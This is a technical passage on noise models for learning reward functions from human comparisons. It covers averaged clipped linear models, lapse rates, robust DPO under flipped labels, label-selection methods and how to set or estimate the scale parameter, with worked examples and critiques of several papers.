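Inside the range from −M to M, the slope of the averaged curve is

F′(z) = log(M/|z|)/(2M)

This slope falls to zero at a margin of M, so the curve levels off smoothly where the fixed clipped line has a corner. The slope is infinite at a margin of zero, so under the averaged model experts are surprisingly good at telling near-equal options apart. At a margin of 0.01M, the better option has a 52.8% chance of being chosen, compared with 51.4% under the Gaussian curve in the table.

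The steepness comes entirely from cut-offs close to zero, where the expert is almost infallible. If δ were uniform between some m > 0 and M, the slope at zero would be finite, at log(M/m)/(2(M − m)). None of the papers gives evidence that people's cut-offs get close to zero, so the steepness reflects a convenient choice of range rather than a finding about experts. It has fairly little effect, because the slope grows only logarithmically as the margin shrinks. The averaged curve is steeper than the Gaussian near zero but already flatter at a margin of 0.07M, and even at a millionth of M its slope is only five times the Gaussian's slope at zero.

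More seriously, the averaged model still gives probability zero to a mistake at a margin of M or more. A single such mistake rules out the true reward function, however many correct answers follow. The fresh cut-off protects against mistakes that are large compared with the expert's usual ones, but not against mistakes larger than the designer thought possible. An expert could make such a mistake at any time by pressing the wrong button during a very obvious comparison.

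The averaged model penalizes mistakes below that limit fairly lightly. An answer that contradicts a margin of 0.75M adds 4.1 to the negative log-likelihood, compared with 5.3 under the matched Gaussian. Above about 0.95M, the averaged model's penalty is larger than the Gaussian's, and it rises to infinity at M, where the Gaussian's is only 8.2.

Averaging also destroys a convenient property of the original model. With a fixed δ, the logarithm of the choice probability curves downward between −δ and δ and is flat above δ, so the model is log-concave. An average of log-concave curves need not be log-concave, and this one is not. Its second derivative is −1/(2Mz), which is positive for negative margins. Log-concavity requires F·F″ ≤ (F′)². With x = log(M/|z|), this condition becomes

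exp(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²

for negative margins, and it fails when x exceeds about 1.79. The curve is therefore not log-concave between z = −0.17M and z = 0, which is where small mistakes lie.

For example, set M = 1 and suppose that a single weight t is unknown. Two answers have margins t − 0.05 and −t − 0.05, which add up to −0.1, so at least one answer must be wrong. Under a log-concave model with a symmetric curve, the best estimate is t = 0, which makes both answers slightly wrong. Under the averaged model, t = 0 is a local minimum of the likelihood. The likelihood is 0.160 there and rises to peaks of 0.172 at about t = 0.075 and t = −0.075, where one answer is right and the other is more clearly wrong. A hill-climbing program that starts from a random point could end at either peak.

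The dip between the peaks is shallow, and Akrour and colleagues average over many weight vectors instead of looking for the single best one. They also restrict the weights to the surface of a sphere, where even a log-concave likelihood could have more than one peak. The loss of log-concavity matters more to anyone who uses the formula to maximise the likelihood.

### How much reward the noise can cost

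The robot also has to decide which behaviour to show next. Akrour and colleagues score a pair by its expected utility of selection, which is the expected reward of whichever of the two options the expert picks. If the expert never erred, this would always be the better of the two. When she can err, she loses the margin z with probability 1 − F(z), so for a given reward function the expected loss is

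z·(1 − F(z)) = z/2 − (z²/(2M))·(1 + log(M/z))

for margins between 0 and M. The loss is small at both ends of this range. Near zero, mistakes are common but cost little, and near M, they are costly but almost never happen. Setting the derivative to zero gives

M − z = 2z·log(M/z)

One solution is z = M, where the loss is zero. The other is z ≈ 0.285M, where the expert errs 17.9% of the time and the expected loss reaches its maximum of about 0.0509M, or M/19.64.

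Akrour and colleagues give the same maximum, M/19.6433, and write it as (M/(2λ))·(1 − (1 + log λ)/λ), but they define λ inconsistently. Under the definition in their lemma, λ is about 3.51, which is correct. In the proof in the 2013 supplement, they define λ as the reciprocal, about 0.285, and the formula then gives the wrong result.

The bound lets the program choose its pair as though the expert never erred. Ideally, the program would score pairs by expected posterior utility, the expected reward of the best behaviour it could choose after the expert answers. This takes more computation than the selection score, because evaluating a single pair means solving two further optimisation problems. Viappiani and Boutilier showed in 2010 that without noise, the best pair under the selection score is just as good as the best pair under the ideal one. Akrour and colleagues extend this to fallible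 experts. Noise can only lower the ideal score, and it lowers the selection score of any pair by at most M/19.64, so the pair chosen by ignoring noise comes within M/19.64 of the best available. The program still allows for errors when it updates the posterior.

For the e-puck, M was 1/2, so the loss from the shortcut is at most 0.025, while the largest possible margin is √2, or about 1.41. The typical loss should be lower, since the bound is reached only if the margin is 0.285M under every plausible reward function. If the margins were spread evenly between 0 and M, the average loss would be M/36.

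Akrour and colleagues present being able to do such analysis as an advantage of their model over the Gaussian, but the same argument works for other noise models. With a fixed cut-off, the largest expected loss is δ/8, at a margin of δ/2. With Gaussian noise, it is about 0.17s, which for the matched curve in the table is 0.049M, almost the same as for the averaged model. All of these figures measure the reward lost on the next choice, not how many more questions the robot will have to ask because the expert is fallible.

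### The e-puck trial in detail

The e-puck trial was the first test of the averaged model with human answers. The task was a simplified version of docking, in which swarm robots line up precisely and join to form a larger machine. The e-puck's camera had a resolution of 52 by 39 pixels and took four images a second. The program used the position of the target robot's lights in the image to work out which of 16 states the e-puck was in, then chose one of five actions: stay still, move forward, move back, turn left or turn right. A policy assigned one action to each state, so there were about 150 billion possible policies.

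The program had a table of how each action was likely to change the state, so it used the expert's comparisons only to learn which states were worth being in. It described each trajectory by the weighted shares of time spent in each state, which added up to one. The margin would reach its maximum, √2, if one trajectory stayed in the best state the whole time, the other stayed in the worst, and the expert cared only about those two states. Akrour and colleagues point out that setting M to √2/2 would rule out mistakes once the margin exceeded half the maximum. For the e-puck they chose a somewhat lower value, 1/2.

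That is still a cautious choice. Under the uniform prior, about five in six weight vectors give a margin of less than 1/2 between spending all the time in one given state and spending all of it in another. At the start, then, the program assigned some probability to a mistake in almost any comparison the expert might face.

In the run where the expert's third answer was wrong, the robot recovered after the next one, and the averaged curve shows how one answer could be enough. Suppose the mistaken answer contradicts one weight vector by a margin of 0.05 and agrees with another by 0.05. The mistake doubles the odds of the second vector relative to the first. If the next answer supports the first by 0.125 and contradicts the second by 0.125, it multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by about four, which more than offsets the mistake.

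In that run, the weights of some states between the starting point and the goal also rose at first and then fell. Early on, a robot that gets halfway is better than one that wanders off, so the halfway states look valuable. Once the robot can reach the goal, spending time in those states only delays it. The program corrected the inflated weights by collecting more comparisons, as it had done with the mistaken answer, although here the expert had made no mistake.

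The trial shows that the method works on a real robot with a fallible expert, but not that the averaged model was responsible for the recovery, because Akrour and colleagues did not rerun the same answers with Gaussian noise or with none. The experts were also the researchers themselves, who knew what the robot was supposed to learn. In the follow-up work, they used the same noise model to teach Nao, a humanoid robot, to reach target positions such as a raised hand. This took an average of 10 comparisons with 13 states and 24 with 20 states, over five runs. On their 2014 poster, they report that all the experts, themselves included, made mistakes.

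### The linear link and the clipped exponential

The poster omits δ from the middle part of the clipped linear model, giving it as (1 + z)/2, which is correct only when δ = 1. Some work on dueling bandits uses this formula, called the linear link. In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks two options, learns which one won, and tries to find the best option without using many comparisons on poor ones. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1, so the line needs no clipping.

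The linear link makes rewards easy to estimate by counting wins. An option's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent is 1/2 plus half the difference between its reward and the average reward, so win rates against random opponents give the rewards up to a constant. Under an S-shaped curve, the win rate also depends on how the opponents' rewards are spread. But the linear link makes a strong assumption about the expert, who must be right exactly 60% of the time whenever two rewards differ by 0.2 and can be certain only when comparing a perfect option with a worthless one.

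Another clipped formula comes from research on robot driving and manipulation. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, start from the logistic model but replace it with a simpler function to speed up sampling:

G(z) = min(1, exp(z))

Here z is the margin in favour of the option the expert chose. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) uses the same replacement. Its logistic formula has a scale parameter, which the clipped version omits.

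Both papers build on *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which weighted candidate reward functions with a log-concave distribution and chose questions to eliminate as many of them as possible. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) attributes the ordinary logistic curve to the same work. The two descriptions of the 2017 work are compatible if the clipped exponential is a substitute for the logistic model rather than a separate theory of how people err.

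The algebra supports this reading. The values of G for the two possible answers add up to 1 + exp(−|z|) instead of 1, so G is not a link function. Dividing G(z) by this sum gives 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the clipped exponential is the logistic model without its normalising factor. Unlike the missing M in the survey's formula, that factor depends on the reward function, so leaving it out changes the posterior. Compared with the logistic model, G favours reward functions that rate the two options about equally, by a factor of up to two per answer.

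G and the clipped linear model are both log-concave, and in both the likelihood stops rising with the margin once an answer fits well enough, which for G happens at a margin of zero. They penalize mistakes very differently. The negative logarithm of G is zero for an answer that fits and |z| for one that doesn't, so the penalty grows steadily but stays finite, and no single answer can rule out the true reward function.

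Because the factor is missing, weights of zero, which give all options equal reward, score 1 on every answer under G, as high as weights that fit every answer perfectly. Under the logistic model, they would score 0.5 per answer. Biyik and colleagues allow any weight vector of length up to one, including zero. With more than a few features, though, vectors close to zero are such a tiny part of that space that they should have little influence on the average.

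## Errors that do not shrink with the margin

Experts can slip at any margin, but the Gaussian, logistic and clipped linear models all give slips zero or near-zero probability when the margin is wide. The usual remedy is to add a second source of error that does not depend on the margin.

### The lapse rate

Suppose the expert answers a share ε of the questions at random and the rest according to a link function F. A random answer picks the first option half the time, so

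P(first option chosen) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)·F(z)

With ε = 0.1, this probability never falls below 5% or rises above 95%.

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Someone judging which of two lights is brighter will occasionally blink or lose concentration, and so get even an easy trial wrong. Psychophysicists often use "lapse rate" to mean the error rate on easy trials, which is ε/2 in this formula, so a lapse rate of 5% can correspond to ε = 0.1.

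Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this mixture with a logistic F and ε = 0.1 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, even when the difference in reward is extreme. Their contractors compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of one- to two-second video clips per task, taking three to five seconds per answer on average, so some slips seem inevitable.

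The 10% figure is an assumption, though, and the paper reports no test of it. The paper mentions that its modifications helped in early experiments, but none of the six variants in its ablation study (which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes) removes the allowance for random answers. That study could not have tested the assumption anyway, because its labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so they contained no mistakes.

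"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared human labels with labels generated by a program. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. The paper lists human error as one possible explanation, along with disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace at which the labels arrived.

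### What a contradicting answer costs

The table shows the negative log-likelihood of an answer that contradicts the margin. The logistic curve has a slope of 1.702, and the averaged clipped linear curve has M = 3.45s. These values bring each curve close to the Gaussian.

| Margin against the answer | Gaussian | Logistic | Averaged clipped linear | Gaussian with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
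| 2s | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3s | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 6s | 20.7 | 10.2 | infinite | 3.0 |

The Gaussian and logistic penalties keep growing with the margin, but the mixture's penalty levels off at log(2/ε), which is 3.0 for ε = 0.1, whether F is the Gaussian or the logistic curve.

The mixture's loss levels off because the model allows for answers given at random. If an answer contradicts the margin by 1s, the model in the last column gives a 26% chance that the expert was answering at random. At 3s, the chance is 98%. The gradient of the mixture's loss equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by the chance that the answer was not random, so a large contradiction hardly changes the estimated reward.

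The choice of noise model greatly affects how quickly a program recovers from a slip. Suppose one slip contradicts the true reward function by 6s and agrees with a rival function by 6s, and every later answer correctly supports the true function by 1s and contradicts the rival by 1s. Under the Gaussian model, it takes 13 such answers for the true function to move back ahead, compared with seven under the logistic and three under the mixture.

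Mixing in a different curve doesn't necessarily help. *Model-free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth et al., 2016) uses a "combined" likelihood that mixes a step function with a sigmoid. In a weighted average, the step function adds nothing to the probability of a contradicting answer. With equal weights and a logistic sigmoid, the penalty for that answer is the logistic penalty plus log 2 (about 0.7), which still grows with the margin.

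### The price of levelling off

A loss that rises and then levels off as the margin moves further against an answer cannot be convex, because the slope of a convex loss never decreases in that direction.

Suppose two answers depend on a single unknown weight t, with margins t − 3s and −t − 3s. The margins sum to −6s, so at least one answer is wrong by at least 3s whatever t is. The Gaussian model's best estimate is t = 0, which makes both answers wrong by 3s, for a total penalty of 13.2. Under the mixture, the total penalty is 5.9 at t = 0 but only 3.0 at t = 6s or t = −6s, where one answer fits comfortably and the other is treated as a slip.

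Treating one answer as a slip is arguably more sensible than assuming two serious errors. But the program then has to identify which answer was the slip, and when many answers conflict, there are many possible combinations of slips. Gradient descent can settle on a poor combination. It can also start so far from the true rewards that correct answers look like slips and have little influence. Starting with all rewards nearly equal reduces this danger, because every answer then begins with 90% of its usual weight.

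For neural reward models the price is lower, since their fitting problem isn't convex in the first place.

### Three losses for flipped labels

Work on language models usually describes slips as flipped labels. With probability η, the dataset records the opposite of the answer the expert would otherwise have given. Half of random answers are flips in this sense, so a random-answer rate of ε gives η = ε/2, and Christiano and colleagues' 10% of random answers amounts to a flip rate of 5%. Many papers use ε for the flip rate, so it is easy to be off by a factor of two.

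Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare ways of allowing for flips in direct preference optimization. Let z be the margin in favour of the recorded answer, F the logistic curve and L(z) = −log F(z) the ordinary loss. The loss for the opposite answer is then L(−z). There are three candidates:

- **Exact likelihood:** −log((1 − η)·F(z) + η·F(−z))
- **Label smoothing:** (1 − η)·L(z) + η·L(−z)
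- **Robust DPO:** ((1 − η)·L(z) − η·L(−z))/(1 − 2η)

The first is the lapse-rate mixture again. Eric Mitchell proposed the second for DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed the third.

Their argument for it is that flips cancel out on average. Write L₁ for the loss on the answer the expert would have given and L₂ for the loss on its opposite. With probability 1 − η there is no flip, and the robust loss is ((1 − η)·L₁ − η·L₂)/(1 − 2η). With probability η there is a flip, and L₁ and L₂ swap places. The average is

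[(1 − η)·((1 − η)·L₁ − η·L₂) + η·((1 − η)·L₂ − η·L₁)]/(1 − 2η)

The two L₂ terms cancel. L₁ is left with the factor (1 − η)² − η², which equals 1 − 2η, so the average is exactly L₁. Given enough data, the robust loss on flipped labels behaves like the ordinary loss on clean ones.

The formulas for smoothing and robust DPO differ mainly by a sign. For the logistic loss, L(−z) = L(z) + z, so smoothing simplifies to L(z) + η·z and robust DPO to L(z) − η·z/(1 − 2η). Smoothing therefore adds to the loss when there is a wide margin in favour of the recorded answer, whereas robust DPO subtracts from it.

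Suppose an expert would prefer response A 90% of the time, and 10% of the labels are flipped. A then wins 82% of the recorded comparisons. With plenty of data, training with the ordinary loss gives A a probability of 82%, and robust DPO recovers the original 90%. Smoothing gives 76%, because it in effect adds the noise a second time. It may still be useful when data are scarce and the main danger is overconfidence.

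Chowdhury and colleagues object to the exact likelihood because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. It is biased in this sense, but its minimum is still in the right place if η is correct, and in this example it also recovers 90%. They left it out of their experiments, so they don't show whether robust DPO improves on it.

The robust loss corrects for flips only on average and does not protect against any single answer. When an answer contradicts a wide margin, the robust loss rises faster than the ordinary one, by 12.5% for η = 0.1. The fitting problem still stays as convex as it was, because the correction adds only a linear term. This property is specific to the logistic model. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest extending their method to the probit model, but there the correction is curved and makes the loss non-convex.

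Flips also increase the amount of data needed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the flip rate. Keeping the bound constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons as it would without flips. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, four times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

### When the flip rate is wrong

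The derivation assumes that η is known. If the true rate differs from the assumed rate η′, robust DPO learns the probability

(recorded win rate − η′)/(1 − 2η′)

In the example, where A wins 82% of recorded comparisons, assuming a 5% flip rate instead of 10% puts A's true win rate at 86%, a modest underestimate. Assuming 15% gives 96%, and assuming 20% gives 103%. No margin can produce a win rate above 100%, so at 20% the loss has no minimum, and the margin keeps growing until a limit on the weights or the end of training stops it. When the flip rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess low.

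If flips are more common in hard comparisons, the same formula shows that assuming a single average flip rate exaggerates wide margins and understates narrow ones. Suppose an expert has a true preference of 98% and a flip rate of zero on an easy pair, and a true preference of 60% and a flip rate of 20% on a hard pair. If the program assumes a flip rate of 10% for both, it estimates true preferences of 110% for the easy pair and 57.5% for the hard one.

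### Tests with 40% of labels flipped

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews from the IMDb website in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the average rewards were:

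| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Ordinary DPO, flipped labels | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing, flipped labels | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO, flipped labels | 0.99 |

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained separate reward models on flipped labels and used them to train the language model. The average reward was 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. They describe this pattern as similar to the one for DPO, but smoothing hurt with DPO and clearly helped with the reward models. The value of smoothing seems to depend on the training method as well as on the noise.

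This was close to an ideal case for the robust loss, because the flips were uniform and near-ties had been removed. A test on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers, was less artificial, because nobody knew the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO at that rate improved the win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. The comparison is a little unfair to smoothing, because they reused the rate chosen for robust DPO.

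### Getting the order right despite flips

A program that only has to identify the better option may not need a correction. Flips at any rate below 50% make the better option win less often, but still more than half the time.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) turns this intuition into a guarantee for DPO and two related methods. It covers both uniform flips and logistic noise with an adjustable scale. The theory represents prompts as points on a high-dimensional sphere, in two clusters that call for opposite answers, and applies to a limited number of training steps. With enough data and well-separated clusters, the share of new comparisons that the model orders wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. The remaining gap to 50% is proportional to √(log N/N), where N is the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000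 to 10,000 comparisons shrinks it by a factor of about 2.7.

The guarantee depends heavily on how tight the clusters are. The bound on the error falls exponentially with d·γ²/(5·(2 + γ)), where d is the number of dimensions and γ measures tightness. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, this exponent is 273 for γ = 1 but only 3.9 for γ = 0.1.

Im and Li checked the geometry on datasets of statements that express a particular attitude or trait, and found that Llama's representations had nearly equal lengths and clustered around one direction. But in their theory, the choice is always between the same two response tokens, which is a much more orderly problem than comparing, for example, two long answers to a medical question.

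Another approach changes the loss so that uneven flips matter less. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss 1 − tanh(α·z), where α sets the steepness. This loss is twice the probability that a logistic model with slope 2α gives to the opposite answer, so it never exceeds 2.

Flip the label, and a loss of ℓ becomes 2 − ℓ. The average loss with flips is therefore

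(1 − η)·ℓ + η·(2 − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)·ℓ + 2η

If η is the same for every comparison, this only rescales the total loss and adds a constant, so the best reward function stays the same. If η varies, some comparisons count for more than others. This unequal weighting doesn't matter if one reward function fits all the unflipped answers perfectly, because that function is then the best for each comparison separately. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for the limit of very large α, provided every flip rate is below one half. The program doesn't need the rates as input.

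In that limit, however, the loss only counts wrong answers, so it doesn't depend on the size of the margin and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In practice, α has to be smaller, and the guarantee for uneven flips then holds only approximately. In three simulated control tasks, the new loss did as well as the usual logistic loss or better. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced more distinct driving styles.

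### Leaving out suspicious labels

A program can also drop labels that seem unreliable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SelectiveRM. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions, and it penalizes a match more if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label disagrees with the prediction. It matches only a fixed share κ of the data, so it leaves out the labels with the highest penalties, which tend to conflict with the labels of similar texts.

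Pan and colleagues took three datasets that they considered fairly clean, flipped some of the training labels and compared SelectiveRM with 15 other noise-handling methods. The models predicted a score for each single response rather than the winner of a pair. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test data:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
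| Correction with estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Best rival method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

F-correction, in the second row, adjusts the loss for the estimated rate at which each kind of label turns into another, and it helped only a little. A version of SelectiveRM that ignored the meaning of the texts still reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062, so most of SelectiveRM's gain comes from leaving out labels.

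Better reward models also made language models somewhat safer. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

SelectiveRM still depends on knowing the noise level, because it works best when κ is about one minus the share of wrong labels. It also relies on similar texts having similar correct labels, so an annotator with unusual but sincere tastes would look much like a careless one.

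### How many labels are wrong

Published estimates vary enormously. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier contradicts, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

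The last two figures are hard to believe as flip rates. By Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, a flip rate of 39% would require about 20 times as many comparisons, and 47.8% about 500 times as many.

A more likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won, while the other three datasets contain ratings of individual responses. A poor response can win because the other was worse, and a classifier given only the winner may then flag a correct label.

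Im and Li cite two other papers for the claim that more than 25% of HH-RLHF is noise, while robust DPO worked best on the same data with its flip rate, η, set to 10%. The two figures measure different things. η covers only flips beyond ordinary logistic noise, while estimates based on disagreement with a classifier or a second judge also count near-ties, on which two careful people could easily differ.

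None of them isolates the lapse rate, ε. The most direct way to measure it would be to give annotators some pairs with an obvious answer, where almost every error is a lapse. If annotators choose at random when they lapse, they still pick the right answer half the time, so doubling the error rate on those pairs gives an estimate of ε.

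## The scale parameter and the expert's reliability

The lapse rate ε is a share of answers, so it does not depend on the units of reward. The scale parameters σ, s, δ and M are measured in those units, and we cannot determine the size of a unit from comparisons.

Doubling a noise model's scale parameter along with every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. With Gaussian noise, for example, the expert picks the better option 84% of the time when the reward margin and the scale s are both 2, and also when both are 4.

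Comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward margin between two options to the noise in the expert's judgement. An expert with strong preferences and unreliable judgement can therefore answer just like one with mild preferences and reliable judgement, and collecting more comparisons won't distinguish them.

The scale of the rewards doesn't matter if the program only has to rank options, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does matter if the program weighs the reward against something else. For example, developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving that penalty.

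### Choosing a unit

Designers settle the matter by holding one quantity constant. Their choice determines what the noise parameter means.

| Held constant | What the noise parameter then measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | Noise relative to the overall strength of the expert's preferences | The e-puck, with M = 1/2 and a largest possible margin of √2 |
| The noise itself | Nothing, because the size of the rewards now carries the expert's reliability | Neural reward models with a logistic scale of 1 |
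| The range of rewards, such as 0 to 1 | Noise as a share of the gap between the worst and best options | Dueling bandits with a linear link |

The drawback of unit-length weights is that the typical margin depends on the number of features. For a weight vector drawn at random, the margin between spending all the time in one state and all of it in another has a standard deviation of √(2/D), where D is the number of states. The standard deviation is 0.35 for 16 states, 0.28 for 25 and 0.02 for 4,096. An M of 1/2 is a cautious choice for the e-puck, but with 4,096 features it would mean that the expert is close to guessing on nearly every question.

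If the model fixes the noise level, a careless expert's comparisons produce a reward function with small differences between options. Two people with the same tastes but different levels of care then get rewards on different scales, and we can't tell from the rewards alone whether small differences reflect weak preferences or carelessness.

When rewards are rescaled to a fixed range, the meaning of σ depends on which options are in the pool. Suppose the rewards of ten decent behaviours run from 0 to 1, and the designer adds a crash with a reward of −9. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 again shrinks the differences between the original ten to a tenth of their size. If σ stays the same, the model now describes an expert who is ten times as noisy on the old comparisons.

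In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues use M = 1 for the least competent expert in a grid world, but call M = 1 the low-noise setting in a bicycle-balancing task. They don't explain the difference. Presumably the margins are wider in the bicycle task, so the expert errs less often at the same M.

### Setting the scale by hand

A designer can set the scale from a guess about the expert's error rate. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and she thinks the expert would choose the better of two options 95% of the time when their rewards differ by 0.25. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, s should be 0.25/1.645, or 0.15, which makes σ about 0.11. The same guess gives M = 0.43 for the averaged clipped linear model.

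*POLAR*, the toolbox for robotics, leaves the scale to the user, who should choose it based on both the expected noise and the range of the reward. It accepts three kinds of feedback, each with its own scale. Comparisons get the smallest scale, and suggestions get a larger one because a person wearing a robotic exoskeleton may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable. Ratings in ordered categories get the largest because earlier studies found that people give numerical scores less reliably than comparisons. This ordering is easier to defend than any particular value, since all three kinds of feedback concern the same reward function and so share its unit.

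### Estimating σ from repeated answers

If we know the margin, we can estimate the scale by repeating a question. Suppose the reward for a calibration exercise is how many metres a robot gets closer to its charging dock. In one recording the robot stops half a metre closer than in another. The expert sees this pair 20 times, mixed in with other pairs so that she doesn't just remember her last answer, and picks the better recording 16 times.

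1. The share of correct answers is 16/20 = 0.8.
2. Under the Gaussian model Φ(z/s) = 0.8, so z/s = 0.84.
3. The margin z is 0.5 metres, so s = 0.5/0.84 = 0.59 metres.
4. The noise on one option is σ = s/√2 = 0.42 metres.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of σ. A 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers runs from 58% to 92%, which corresponds to σ between 0.25 and 1.7 metres. With 160 correct answers out of 200, the interval for σ would be 0.34 to 0.55 metres.

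How well σ can be estimated also depends on which pair the expert compares. If the options are equally good, she is right half the time whatever σ is, and if one is far better, she is nearly always right. With many repetitions, the most informative margin between the options is about 1.6s, where she is right 94% of the time. But with only 20 repetitions at that margin, there is a 30% chance that she makes no mistakes, which makes the estimate of σ zero.

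The calculation also assumes that every mistake is due to the size of the margin. If the expert answers 10% of questions at random, the same 16 correct answers give a σ of 0.37 instead of 0.42. Repeatedly asking about a second pair with a much wider margin would help distinguish the two sources of error.

Most projects have no pair with a known margin, because the reward is what they want to learn. Repeating a comparison then gives only the ratio of the margin to the scale s, which is 0.84 here.

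### Letting the answers choose the scale

A program can treat the scale as unknown and look for the reward function and scale that together make the observed answers most probable. It still has to fix the size of the rewards, for example by requiring the weights to have unit length.

This goes wrong when some reward function fits every answer. The likelihood then keeps rising as s shrinks towards zero, which would mean that the expert is infallible. A perfect fit is likely when there are few answers. The e-puck's time shares add up to one, so a comparison has 15 independent features rather than 16. If the trajectories are varied enough, some weight vector will fit any 15 answers perfectly, even if the expert tossed a coin for each one. With 30 coin tosses, the chance of a perfect fit is still one half. The e-puck needed about five answers, which is far too few to estimate how reliable the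 expert was.

Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, faced a similar shortage of data when they helped users find settings for animated fluids. Akrour and colleagues report Brochu and colleagues' warning that interactive learning provides too little evidence to tune a Gaussian process's parameters accurately, which makes the estimated reward worse. The warning is about Gaussian processes in general, but a few dozen answers are just as inadequate for tuning the noise scale. The animation system compensated with prior beliefs based on earlier runs or expert knowledge.

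### Averaging over plausible scales

A program can put a prior on the scale instead of fixing it at one value. In the example of the robot and its dock, σ might be 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre, each equally likely at the start. After the expert answers 16 of 20 comparisons correctly, the probabilities are 16%, 64% and 20%, respectively.

The program can now predict how likely the expert is to be right about a pair with a margin of one metre. The single best estimate, σ = 0.42, gives a 95% chance. Averaging over the three values gives 90%, which means twice as many errors. The average is lower mainly because of the one-in-five chance that she is much less reliable than her answers so far suggest. The clipped linear model averages over δ for the same purpose, though in that model each answer has its own cut-off.

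Simpson and Gurevych's *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* fixes the noise at s = 1, so it puts the prior on the size of the rewards. The reward function has a prior variance V, and 1/V has a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers. In most of the paper's experiments on one person's preferences, the prior mean of 1/V is 0.01. Rewards then have a standard deviation of about 10, while the noise on a comparison is only 1, so the model treats the expert as very reliable before any comparisons are observed.

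As it learns, it updates the mean of 1/V to

(α₀ + m/2)/(β₀ + S/2)

where α₀ and β₀ come from the prior, m is the number of representative items, and S is the sum of their squared rewards, adjusted for correlations and uncertainty. With α₀ = 1, β₀ = 100, 100 uncorrelated items and a mean squared reward of 4, this is 51/300. That corresponds to a V of about 6, so even with 100 items the prior still pulls the rewards towards a larger size than the fitted ones.

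Someone still has to choose α₀ and β₀. For one dataset, Simpson and Gurevych tested values from 0.1 to 1,000 on held-out answers from sushi eaters. For another, they compared values of β₀ as far apart as 2 and 20,000. The prior makes the exact choice less critical, but they still had to tune the prior on data that a robot with one expert and 20 answers would not have.

### When the robot underrates the expert

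If the scale is so hard to estimate, it is useful to know what effect a wrong value has. Akrour and colleagues tested this in their simulated 25-state grid world. The robot started in the centre and had to reach a corner. It could move in four directions or stay where it was. Half of its attempts to move failed, as did every attempt to walk into a wall. Rewards halved with each step away from the goal, from 1 in the goal state to 1/256 in the opposite corner. Each trajectory lasted 300 time steps.

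Akrour and colleagues simulated an expert whose answers were drawn from the averaged clipped linear model with an upper bound of ME. The robot assumed the same model with an upper bound of MA. A larger ME means a less competent expert, and a larger MA means that the robot assumes a less competent expert. They tested the six combinations of the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in which MA was at least as large as ME. They followed each combination for 60 comparisons and averaged the results over 21 runs.

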